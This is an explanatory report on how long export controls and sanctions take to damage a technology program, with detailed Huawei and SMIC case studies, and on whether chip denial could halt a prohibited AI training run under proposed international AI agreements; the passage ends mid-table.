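# How long export controls and sanctions take to damage a technology program, and whether they could stop an AI training run in time

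## What is the lag between denial and damage, and how is it measured?

The lag between denial and damage is the time from the decision to deny technology to a target until the target's output falls below what it would otherwise have been. Technology denial means cutting off a state or company from goods, parts, software, services or computing power. Governments sometimes do this to slow another country's technology programs. They use export controls, which restrict the goods, software and know-how that sellers may send abroad, and sanctions, which are broader penalties that also cover payments, assets and services. The damage is rarely immediate, because the target has parts in stock and machines already running, and sellers in other countries may take over the lost trade.

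The lag matters for proposed international agreements to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, drafts one such treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement, and would respond to a rogue project first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds two kinds of enforcement in the literature: the usual responses to a broken treaty, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, or a scheme in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI hardware and can switch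 it off.

Suppose the signatories have no such keys, and they stop selling chips to a member they catch breaking the agreement. Would that hurt the member soon enough to matter?

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic of machine learning. To train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, a developer links thousands of these chips in a data center and uses them to adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. This process is called a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as thousands of chips working for several months.

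The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and would require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. Models already in use in 2025 had been trained with more than the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

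Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that a treaty could also limit speed, in FLOP per second. Total compute is speed multiplied by running time. This makes it harder to stop a run by denying it chips, because a violator with fewer chips can reach the same total by running longer. Losing half its chips midway would roughly double the time remaining.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a facility drawing 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Using counts by the research group Epoch AI, they put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Those chips keep working even if their owners can't buy more.

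### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting a prohibited project to completing the prohibited AI model. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it has the narrower meaning of the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that this does not include the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon.

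The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment capacity and its stock of enriched uranium so that breakout would take at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal as saying that the year was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". After the United States left the deal, Iran exceeded the caps, and by March 2022 the US estimate had fallen to as little as one week. It fell because of centrifuges and uranium that Iran already had, which no later embargo could have removed. The one-year figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although US officials had long thought it more likely to use covert ones. A breakout time for AI has the same weakness, because it depends on a correct count of the violator's chips.

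Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turned the race between cheating and response into a condition for a pause between two AI powers. If the trailing country secretly resumes development, the leader keeps its lead only if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway. In Gan's example the trailing country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. A year into the pause it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both sides go on accumulating chips. Cheating that begins at month 12 and comes to light ten months later has already succeeded. These figures follow from assumed inputs, among them computing power that doubles every six months, and Gan offers them as illustration.

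In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own program, which it controls. If the response is instead to deny technology, the implementation delay becomes the whole lag between denial and damage, and its length depends largely on what the target has stockpiled. Governments also need time to deliberate after they detect a violation. So denial can stop a prohibited model only if detection, deliberation and the lag together take less time than breakout.

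Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI services. They acknowledge the concern that a determined state might then break out too quickly for others to stop it. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. By leaving chips in place, they accept a shorter breakout time and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

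### How the United States denies technology

Much of the evidence on lags comes from American measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Sellers need a license to send controlled goods to organizations on its Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counted 3,313 firms from 88 countries on the list. For the vast majority of the Chinese firms, BIS presumes that it will refuse the license. The Treasury Department imposes financial sanctions through its list of Specially Designated Nationals. A firm on that list loses access to its US assets and to transactions in dollars, which makes it harder to buy anything abroad.

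A license requirement on American exporters would achieve little if a factory in Taiwan could fill the same order. The foreign direct product rule partly addresses this by extending US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm using US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Listings apply only to named organizations, so an unlisted firm can keep buying. From 2022 BIS added controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China as a whole.

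### The five dates

Five dates make it possible to compare one case of denial with another.

1. The decision: a government resolves to deny the target something.
2. The rule in force: sellers must now comply. A savings clause, which lets shipments under way or existing contracts continue for a set time, postpones this for part of the trade.
3. The fall in supply: less of the denied item reaches the target from all sources together.
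4. The fall in output: the target produces less than it would have produced without the denial.
5. The recovery, if there is one: output returns to the level it would have had.

The lag is the time between the decision to impose controls or sanctions and the fall in the program's output. Officials can usually date the decision and the rule to the day, but dating the later stages takes more work.

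Measuring the effect on supply requires trade data from other countries as well as the one that imposed the controls, because the target may turn to substitution, which means replacing a denied item with one made at home or bought from another country. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research center, tracked monthly trade in 32 semiconductor-related product categories from 2017 to 2024. The controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21%. Over the same period, other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66%, and the increase became visible about eight months after a new control. American customs data alone would have shown the fall in chip supply but not the substitution in machines.

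Effects on output are even harder to measure, because the analyst must estimate what the program would have produced without the controls. A program can grow every year and still suffer damage if it would otherwise have grown faster. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that China's leading chipmaker would have received its first machine of the most advanced type in 2019 had the Dutch government not blocked the sale, and would probably have bought many more. The commentary finds heavy damage to Chinese chipmaking but little to the quality of Chinese AI models. The same controls can therefore have very different lags, depending on which output the analyst measures.

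When there are many targets, statistics can be used to estimate what would have happened without the controls. Albertson and colleagues took the change in each listed Chinese firm's accounts since the year before its listing and subtracted the change at similar firms not yet listed. They attribute losses of 58% in revenue, 36% in total assets and 33% in employment to the listings. This measures the lag only roughly, because the accounts are annual and cannot separate a delay of four months from one of eleven. Only 149 of 1,227 listed firms had enough data, and a firm needed three years of accounts after its listing to qualify, which excludes any that collapsed quickly. A firm's loss can also overstate the country's loss, because the method counts the whole amount as damage even if an unlisted Chinese rival picked up the customers.

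People on both sides tend to date a recovery to suit their argument. The US government cut Huawei off in 2019, and *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the company's new products with advanced chips in 2024 as proof that it had adapted. The launch shows that Huawei could make such devices again, but not how many more it would have sold over those five years if it had not been cut off.

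### Inputs that run out

What happens between the fall in supply and the fall in output depends on the kind of thing denied. Some goods leave the factory inside the product: a chip built into a missile or a phone is gone, and the next missile or phone needs another. For these the target's protection is its stockpile, the goods it has bought ahead and not yet used, and a simple formula gives the delay:

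months until shortage = stockpile / (monthly use − monthly resupply)

Resupply means everything that still arrives, whether under license, from another country, from a new domestic maker or by smuggling. A target with 12 months' stock and no resupply runs out after 12 months. If half of its monthly use still arrives, the stock shrinks half as fast and lasts 24 months. The table extends this example, assuming that output is proportional to the input.

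| Share of monthly use still resupplied | Months until shortage | Output once the stock is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0% |
| 25% | 16 | 25% |
| 50% | 24 | 50% |
| 75% | 48 | 75% |
| 90% | 120 | 90% |

Leaks therefore postpone the shortage, make it milder when it comes, and make it very hard to predict. An analyst who thinks 75% of the old supply still gets through would expect a shortage in four years, but if the true figure is 90%, it would take ten. Nobody knows smuggled volumes well, and CSIS notes that chips are much easier to conceal than chipmaking machines because they are small and produced by the millions.

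The formula measures the lag from the date supply falls, so any time between the decision and that date must be added. Suppose a government announces a ban three months ahead, and the target buys at twice its normal rate until the ban begins. It then has fifteen months' stock instead of twelve and runs short 18 months after the decision. If the ban had taken effect immediately, the shortage would have come at month 12, six months earlier.

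In practice, damage can also come earlier or later than the formula predicts. A factory manager who expects a shortage may ration supplies, so some output is lost sooner but the loss is spread over a longer period. And production of something with hundreds of parts stops when the scarcest part runs out, so a factory with a year's stock of nearly everything will stop after two months if it has only two months' supply of one irreplaceable component.

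### Equipment that keeps working

Chips in a data center and machines in a chip factory are an installed base, meaning durable equipment already in service that isn't consumed by use. When sales stop, the target keeps all the capacity it already had, so the lag can't be calculated by dividing a stockpile by monthly use. The installed base shrinks only by attrition, as equipment fails and the target cannot repair or replace it. The rate of attrition depends on failure rates and access to servicing.

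Cutting off the supply of durable equipment first limits the growth of those who already own some. Heim and Huang made this point in January 2025, when many commentators took the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that the chip controls had failed. They argued that hardware controls work with a lag because Chinese companies were still running data centers built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips. The real test would come when those companies needed to upgrade or expand.

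That loss can grow quickly relative to the computing power the target would otherwise have had. If that power would have doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, and a complete cutoff freezes it instead, the target is 29% below its expected capacity after three months, 50% below after six and 75% below after a year. Under the definition of the lag, damage therefore occurs within the first few months.

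A training run, however, needs a fixed number of operations. If the target has enough chips to complete the run on the day of the cutoff, it still has enough a year later, even if it has fallen far behind its own plans. Heim and Huang therefore judged that export controls would have a harder time affecting an individual training run than a country's whole AI industry. They added that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve users. A government that wanted to finish one prohibited model could move part of that capacity to training, so the shortage would affect chatbot customers first.

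## How long did US restrictions take to hurt Huawei?

Huawei makes phones and telecommunications networks, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs many of the chips inside them, which other companies manufactured. In late 2018, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometer processors, and both hired Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them. (The number denotes a generation of chipmaking, and a smaller number means denser circuits.) The United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019. Huawei's phone shipments held up for more than a year, then fell by well over half within two quarters.

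### The listing of May 2019

The US issued its rule almost as soon as it decided to restrict Huawei. On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List. The rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), applied the usual presumption that license applications would be denied and exempted only shipments already on their way to a port that day.

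Within a week BIS softened the listing with a temporary general license, which allowed some dealings with Huawei without individual approval. It covered maintaining existing networks, supporting phones already sold, and security research, but it did not let Huawei buy parts for new phones. BIS wanted to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers, and the customers wanted more time. By one trade association's count, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS kept renewing the license, and the last renewal, the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to August 13, 2020.

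Huawei could keep making new phones because the listing did not cover most of its chip supply. US controls applied to American goods and to foreign goods with more than a certain percentage of controlled American content. A TSMC chip could fall outside both categories even though it was made with American machines. Intel, Qualcomm and other US companies also kept supplying Huawei with chips they made abroad. Meanwhile, HiSilicon used American software to design replacements for American chips, and foreign factories made the replacements. Industry sources told CSIS that US suppliers were losing sales mainly because of these replacements, not because the listing had stopped them from selling.

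Fortune (2020) reported that the Commerce Department had not enforced the 2019 ban by August 2020. Weak enforcement may partly explain why trade with Huawei continued, but much of that trade was legal. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, complained in May 2020 that Huawei had stepped up its efforts to replace American products, but said it was "still dependent on U.S. technologies" to do so. BIS aimed its next rule at that dependence.

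### The end of TSMC's deliveries

On May 15, 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. The extension's savings clause was much more generous than the listing's. A factory that had begun producing a chip before May 15 could deliver it until midnight on September 14 (Federal Register, 2020).

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). China Economic Review reported that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had accepted no new orders from Huawei since May 15 and did not plan to ship it anything after September 14. So Huawei had four months' notice of the cutoff and received chips throughout that time.

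The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy chips designed by other firms. Analysts already expected it to order many more processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also uses TSMC's factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on August 17 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which applied the license requirement regardless of who had designed the chip. One commenter had asked BIS to lengthen the savings clause from four months to six, to match a realistic production cycle. BIS refused, noting that no other producer had asked for this.

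Sixteen months passed between the listing and TSMC's last delivery, and Huawei used them to stockpile. CSIS calls the stockpile enormous but gives no figure. Some legal supply also continued after September 2020, because BIS agreed to consider applications case by case if the goods could support only 4G or older equipment. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. Actual sales may have been smaller, since a license permits a sale but doesn't require one. Chips also reached Huawei at least once despite the restrictions. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 TSMC found that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, and stopped supplying that customer.

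### Phone shipments before and after

The table shows Huawei's worldwide phone shipments in millions, including those of Honor, its cheaper brand. The figures are market trackers' estimates, which can differ from one another by a few million. The figure for July to September 2020 is the year's total minus the other three quarters.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
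| 2018 | 39 | 54 | 52 | 60 | 205 |
| 2019 | 59 | 57 | 67 | 56 | 239 |
| 2020 | 49 | 56 | 52 | 32 | 189 |

A year after the listing, in the second quarter of 2020, Huawei overtook Samsung to become the world's largest phone seller. This was partly luck, because China, where Huawei made over 70% of its sales, had reopened after the first wave of the pandemic while Samsung's main markets were still in lockdown. Ben Stanton of the market research firm Canalys said, "If it wasn't for COVID-19, it wouldn't have happened."

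Some damage probably came earlier, if we compare Huawei's sales with what they would have been without the restrictions. Huawei shipped 50% more phones than a year earlier in the quarter before the listing, but 6% fewer than a year earlier in the last quarter of 2019. The restrictions had limited its access to Google's Android software, a serious loss abroad but a small one in China, where Google's services are mostly blocked. Counterpoint Research's *Huawei’s Q1 2021 Smartphone Installed Base Share at 9.7%* (2021) found that Huawei had kept up its global market share for a while by gaining share in China.

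It is hard to say how much the restrictions reduced Huawei's sales abroad. Its overseas shipments fell 27% in the second quarter of 2020, which Canalys blames on the restrictions. But Samsung, which was under no restrictions and sold almost nothing in China, fell 30% in the same quarter, so the pandemic alone could explain a drop of that size.

The fall at the end of 2020 is much easier to attribute to the US restrictions. Huawei shipped 32.0 million phones in the last quarter, according to Canalys' *Apple takes global smartphone top spot as iPhone 12 demand surges*. That was about 43% fewer than a year earlier, while the world market shrank by only 2%. Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* reported that Huawei's shipments to retailers in China fell by nearly half in a single quarter "despite huge demand". S&P Global (2021) reported that Huawei had used up its stockpile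 of critical phone components.

Huawei shipped 14.9 million phones in the first quarter of 2021 and ranked seventh in the world, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Caixin's *Huawei Crashes Out of Global Top Five Smartphone-Makers* (2021). It shipped 35.0 million over the whole year, so it averaged about 6.7 million a quarter after March.

### The sale of Honor

Part of that decline came from Huawei's sale of its Honor brand. Statista's *Smartphone unit shipments in China by vendor 2014-2021* (2022) notes that Huawei sold Honor to a Chinese company, Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology, in November 2020. The restrictions did not apply to Honor under its new owner, so it could buy chips again.

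Huawei's phone shipments fell 81.6% in 2021, from 189.7 million to 35.0 million, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Display Daily's *Global Smartphone Market Ends 2021 with 3.4% YoY Growth*. But only the 2020 figure includes Honor, which Huawei sold. Adding back the 39.8 million phones Honor shipped in 2021 makes the decline 61%, which is a fairer measure of what happened to the business Huawei had before the sale.

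Honor's first year as a separate company also shows how much the shortage of parts mattered. Its shipments rose from 3.6 million phones in the first quarter of 2021 to 15.0 million in the fourth, while Huawei, still under the restrictions, had no such rebound.

The restrictions ruined Huawei's phone business, but other Chinese companies made up for the lost sales. According to Omdia, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Realme together shipped about 116 million more phones in 2021 than in 2020, while Huawei and Honor together shipped about 115 million fewer.

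Huawei's revenue fell later than its phone shipments, and by less. It reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, the year TSMC stopped deliveries, and fell 28.5% in 2021, to about 637 billion. According to PhoneArena, Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that phones had been hurt most and that sales to telecom carriers had remained stable. CSIS explains the difference by noting that phones need a far larger number of advanced chips than network equipment does, so by selling Honor and its Intel-based server business, Huawei could save its stockpile for networks and expensive phones.

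### Two lags

Huawei's supply fell in mid-September 2020, and its output clearly fell between October and December. The lag therefore depends on which US decision you count from.

| Counted from | Months until phone shipments fell |
|---|---|
| Entity listing, May 16, 2019 | 16.5 to 19.5 |
| Rule on chips made to Huawei's designs, May 15, 2020 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| Last TSMC deliveries, September 14, 2020 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

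Each range runs from the first to the last day of the quarter. The true lags may be slightly shorter, since shipments between July and September 2020 were already about 23% lower than a year earlier. Huawei may have begun rationing chips while TSMC was still delivering them.

The first two lags differ by a year because the US government took that long to write a rule that covered Huawei's main chip supplier. Officials first restricted what American companies could sell, saw Huawei order its chips from Taiwan, and then restricted the factories there. The savings clause added another four months. These delays make up 16 months of the longer lag, and the remaining weeks or months came after TSMC's deliveries ended.

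Huawei's enormous stockpile protected phone sales only briefly because the company had been using chips so quickly. In the fifteen months after September 2020 it shipped about 67 million phones, as many as it had shipped in a little over three months of 2019. If all of them contained stockpiled chips, the stock that went into phones would have lasted only three or four months at the 2019 pace. This is a rough estimate, since some phones used chips that suppliers sold under license and Huawei kept some stock in reserve. Huawei made the chips last longer by making far fewer phones. It gave network equipment priority for the chips, and sales of that equipment show no comparable fall in 2021, so any fall came later.

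The shorter lag is the better guide to how quickly a government could do damage if it knew the target's suppliers and could restrict all of them at once. Huawei's case suggests that even this would take months, though a government in a greater hurry could have shortened or omitted the four-month savings clause.

### The recovery from August 2023

On August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometer processor. HiSilicon designed the chip, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, produced it although it was under restrictions too. The launch came almost three years after TSMC's last delivery and 51 months after the listing.

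The launch did not bring Huawei's sales back to their old volume. Early in 2023, Huawei told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year. After the launch, according to CSIS, it projected about 40 million, roughly half with the new chip, and analysts close to its suppliers said it expected to sell 60 million in 2024. That would still have been only a quarter of the 240 million it sold in 2019. The new chip also belonged to a generation that Huawei was already selling in 2018.

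Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, doubted that the phone proved much. It sold out almost immediately, suggesting a small supply, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought some units might contain old TSMC chips from the stockpile. Outside estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of chips that are usable, ranged from below 50% to somewhat above it, compared with an industry norm of 90% or more. Owners also found memory chips from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that said it had stopped selling to Huawei.

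Huawei's later results make it hard to dismiss the phone as a one-off, though these doubts were reasonable in 2023. Huawei was among the few brands whose sales grew in the third quarter of 2023, thanks to the Mate 60 series, according to Counterpoint figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade*. Its total revenue rose 22.4% in 2024, from about 704 billion yuan to 862 billion. In 2025 it again sold more phones in China than any other company, although the Chinese market shrank, according to IDC figures in eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*.

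Huawei's revenue reached 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, which The Standard's *Huawei posts 22 percent growth in annual revenue* called the second-highest in the company's history. That was 1% below the 2020 record, but some of it came from a new business, selling technology to carmakers, which brought in 45 billion yuan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. Without those sales, revenue would have been about 6% below the record. Huawei was also growing quickly before the restrictions, so a return to roughly its 2020 size isn't a full recovery.

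### Lost markets and a domestic supply chain

People who think the controls worked point to the phone business. Huawei, with Honor, had 18% of the world market in 2019. By 2021 Huawei's share was 3%, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81% in Huawei's phone*. Samsung and Apple took most of its expensive sales, and Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo took most of the cheaper ones. Huawei returned to first place in China, but that did not restore the global position it held in 2020.

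The opposing view is that Huawei learned to do without American technology because of the controls. Fortune (2025) described the company as thriving and as having "adapted" to the sanctions. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new phones in 2023 and found that between half and two-thirds of the silicon came from China, up from about a third in earlier models. Huawei also replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and by the end of 2025 more than 36 million devices ran its two latest versions, according to TechNode (2026). Huawei (2026) reported spending 192.3 billion yuan, or 21.8% of revenue, on research and development in 2025.

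The controls were only partly responsible for this. China had set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a leading industrial goal in 2015, and Huawei was designing its own processors before the listing. According to CSIS, the effort became more urgent after 2018, as the Chinese leadership began to treat dependence on foreign chips as a threat to national security. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei and SMIC at the center of a new program with two Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Companies that had been content to buy American machines now had a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve.

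Both views fit the evidence, because the loss came first and the domestic supply chain later. For almost three years Huawei had no source of new 5G processors to replace TSMC, and it lost most of its phone sales. But it kept its engineers, and CSIS found no significant decline in the quality of HiSilicon's designs. The United States also could not take back the design software Huawei already had. American vendors stopped renewing its licenses in 2020, yet industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated American software to design the new chip. Huawei lacked a factory to make its chips, and once SMIC could make them, Huawei could sell 5G phones again.

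## Why did SMIC keep advancing after it was cut off?

Since making the chip that brought Huawei back to 5G phones, SMIC has improved its manufacturing process again, still without the most advanced chipmaking machines. It could because it already owned good enough machines and kept buying more for years after the first restrictions. The controls still hurt SMIC, mainly by limiting how many advanced chips it can make and by keeping it out of the next generation.

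### What the controls covered

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export license for SMIC's EUV equipment, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

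BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but the ban covered only items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometers and below. Many machines that can make 7-nanometer chips can also make older ones, so the ban didn't cover them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for any Chinese factory making advanced chips, whether or not its owner was on the list. Fuller (2023) puts the threshold for processors at 14 to 16 nanometers. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch rule covered ASML's next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, only if they could align one chip layer with another to within 1.5 nanometers. This left out the 1980Di, which was good enough to make 10-nanometer chips. In October 2023 the United States extended the limit to 2.4 nanometers, which would cover the 1980Di. In December 2024 it added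 more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory.

### Three generations of 7-nanometer chips

By the time the American rules covered the 1980Di, SMIC had been making 7-nanometer chips for about two years. TechInsights dated the first of them to 2021, within about a year of the Entity listing. SMIC used a second generation of the process for the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, and by 2026 it was using a third, called N+3, for the Kirin 9030 in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

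The research firm SemiAnalysis took the Kirin 9030 apart. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that N+3 packs transistors as densely as N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The technology site Tom's Hardware puts the densities at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for TSMC's N6.

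TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung, so it doesn't qualify as a 5-nanometer process. The Kirin 9030 is also slower than its density might suggest. Its fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as a design that Arm released in 2021. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the chip uses power much less efficiently than foreign rivals.

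SMIC has fallen further behind TSMC, measured in years. TSMC's 7-nanometer chips were in phones by 2018, about three years before SMIC made its first. TSMC's 5-nanometer chips reached phones in 2020, and in 2026 SMIC still had no equivalent.

### How older machines make 7-nanometer chips

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

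Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the printing technique but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. Their smallest half-pitch is therefore about 36 nanometers, which means lines can repeat about every 71 nanometers at best. The finest wiring in N+3 repeats every 32.5 nanometers, less than half that distance.

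SMIC gets around the limit by building one layer out of several coarser patterns. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC now apparently exposes some layers up to four times. Tom's Hardware reports that for the tightest layers, SMIC uses a method that needs fewer exposures but more chemical steps. It prints coarse lines, coats their sides with another material and removes the originals, leaving two thinner lines in place of each one. Doing this twice turns one line into four.

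TSMC also made its first 7-nanometer chips without EUV. So the Dutch government's decision to cancel the license in 2019 had little effect on SMIC until it tried to go beyond 7 nanometers, a step for which TSMC, Samsung and Intel had all switched to EUV. The decision did reduce SMIC's output at 5 nanometers, but only years later.

Making chips this way is expensive, because each extra step takes machine time and can spoil a chip. If 40 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, together they would ruin about a third.

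### The machines SMIC already had, and the ones it could still buy

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. Other Chinese chipmakers also bought equipment early. CSIS found that leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers kept increasing their sales to China as the controls tightened, most likely because customers expected stricter controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably still waiting to be installed, so Chinese factories could keep expanding even after sales stopped.

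Fuller argues that the United States also let SMIC buy equipment that US rules should have blocked, and calls the Mate 60 chip "a direct result of loose licensing". Sales by the big American toolmakers to China dropped for almost three quarters after October 2022, then surged in the third quarter of 2023. That quarter, Chinese companies rushed to buy Dutch and Japanese machines that were not yet controlled, but they also bought heavily from Applied Materials and Lam Research, which already needed licenses. A source close to American equipment makers told Fuller that BIS was widely approving applications with little regard for its technical standards. On paper, some equipment went to SMIC's older factories, although only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly have used it.

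The claim about approvals comes from an anonymous source, but the sales figures and the experience of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, are consistent with it. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 and was much stricter with its licenses. CSIS lists flash memory among the fields where US controls reversed Chinese progress.

Loose licensing after October 2022 can explain how SMIC went on to make 7-nanometer chips in larger numbers, but not how it first made them in 2021. People who judge the controls by the Mate 60 sometimes miss that SMIC had the technology before the controls began. For example, Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, counts it against the controls that the phone appeared only 11 months after the United States imposed them.

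In 2023 Fuller expected that strict licensing, combined with a lack of servicing, would eventually push SMIC back from 7 to 14 nanometers. Three years later this had not happened. Events have been closer to another of Fuller's scenarios, in which the United States grants some licenses and SMIC maintains and somewhat expands its 7-nanometer production.

### Few chips, at a high cost

SMIC's accounts show no sign of damage. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 36.1% from a year earlier, and that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. James argues that the restrictions helped SMIC because Chinese companies that can't order advanced chips abroad have to order them from SMIC. China's share of SMIC's revenue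 rose from 84.1% to 90.2% in the year to mid-2026, according to AnySilicon.

Most of that revenue probably comes from older chips, since advanced ones account for only a small part of SMIC's capacity. Estimates of that part differ widely. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years*, published by the market research firm TrendForce in February 2026, cited a Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at around 7 nanometers. SemiAnalysis had projected 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025 and 60,000 by the end of 2026, according to 3DTested. An estimate from the bank UBS supports the lower figure. Tom's Hardware reports that UBS put Chinese capacity for all chips at 28 nanometers and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and 7-nanometer chips can be only part of that.

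SMIC reports a total capacity of 1.097 million wafers a month, measured in an older, smaller wafer size. One modern wafer counts as 2.25 of these, so 20,000 modern wafers a month would be 4% of SMIC's capacity, and 45,000 would be 9%.

SMIC's yield at 7 nanometers was reportedly still below 50%, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). If the yield were 45%, half of TSMC's rate, SMIC would have to process two wafers to get as many good chips as TSMC gets from one. Blablová and Rahman add that these chips need state support to be economically viable. SMIC's N+3 process may be harder still, and a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects it to have significant yield problems.

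China aims to raise its output to 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years, according to the Nikkei report. TrendForce (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026, and that three new plants for Huawei's AI chips could surpass SMIC's existing output. Capacity was still short in July 2026, when *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described the shortage as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

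### Huawei's AI chips and the memory shortage

Huawei sells AI chips under the name Ascend. Estimates of how many it makes differ by a factor of two or more, partly because some sources count only certain models. The table adds SemiAnalysis's estimates, as reported by The Decoder, and a target reported by Bloomberg, as cited in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

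| Year | Ascend chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | Reported output of the 910B model (Blablová and Rahman) |
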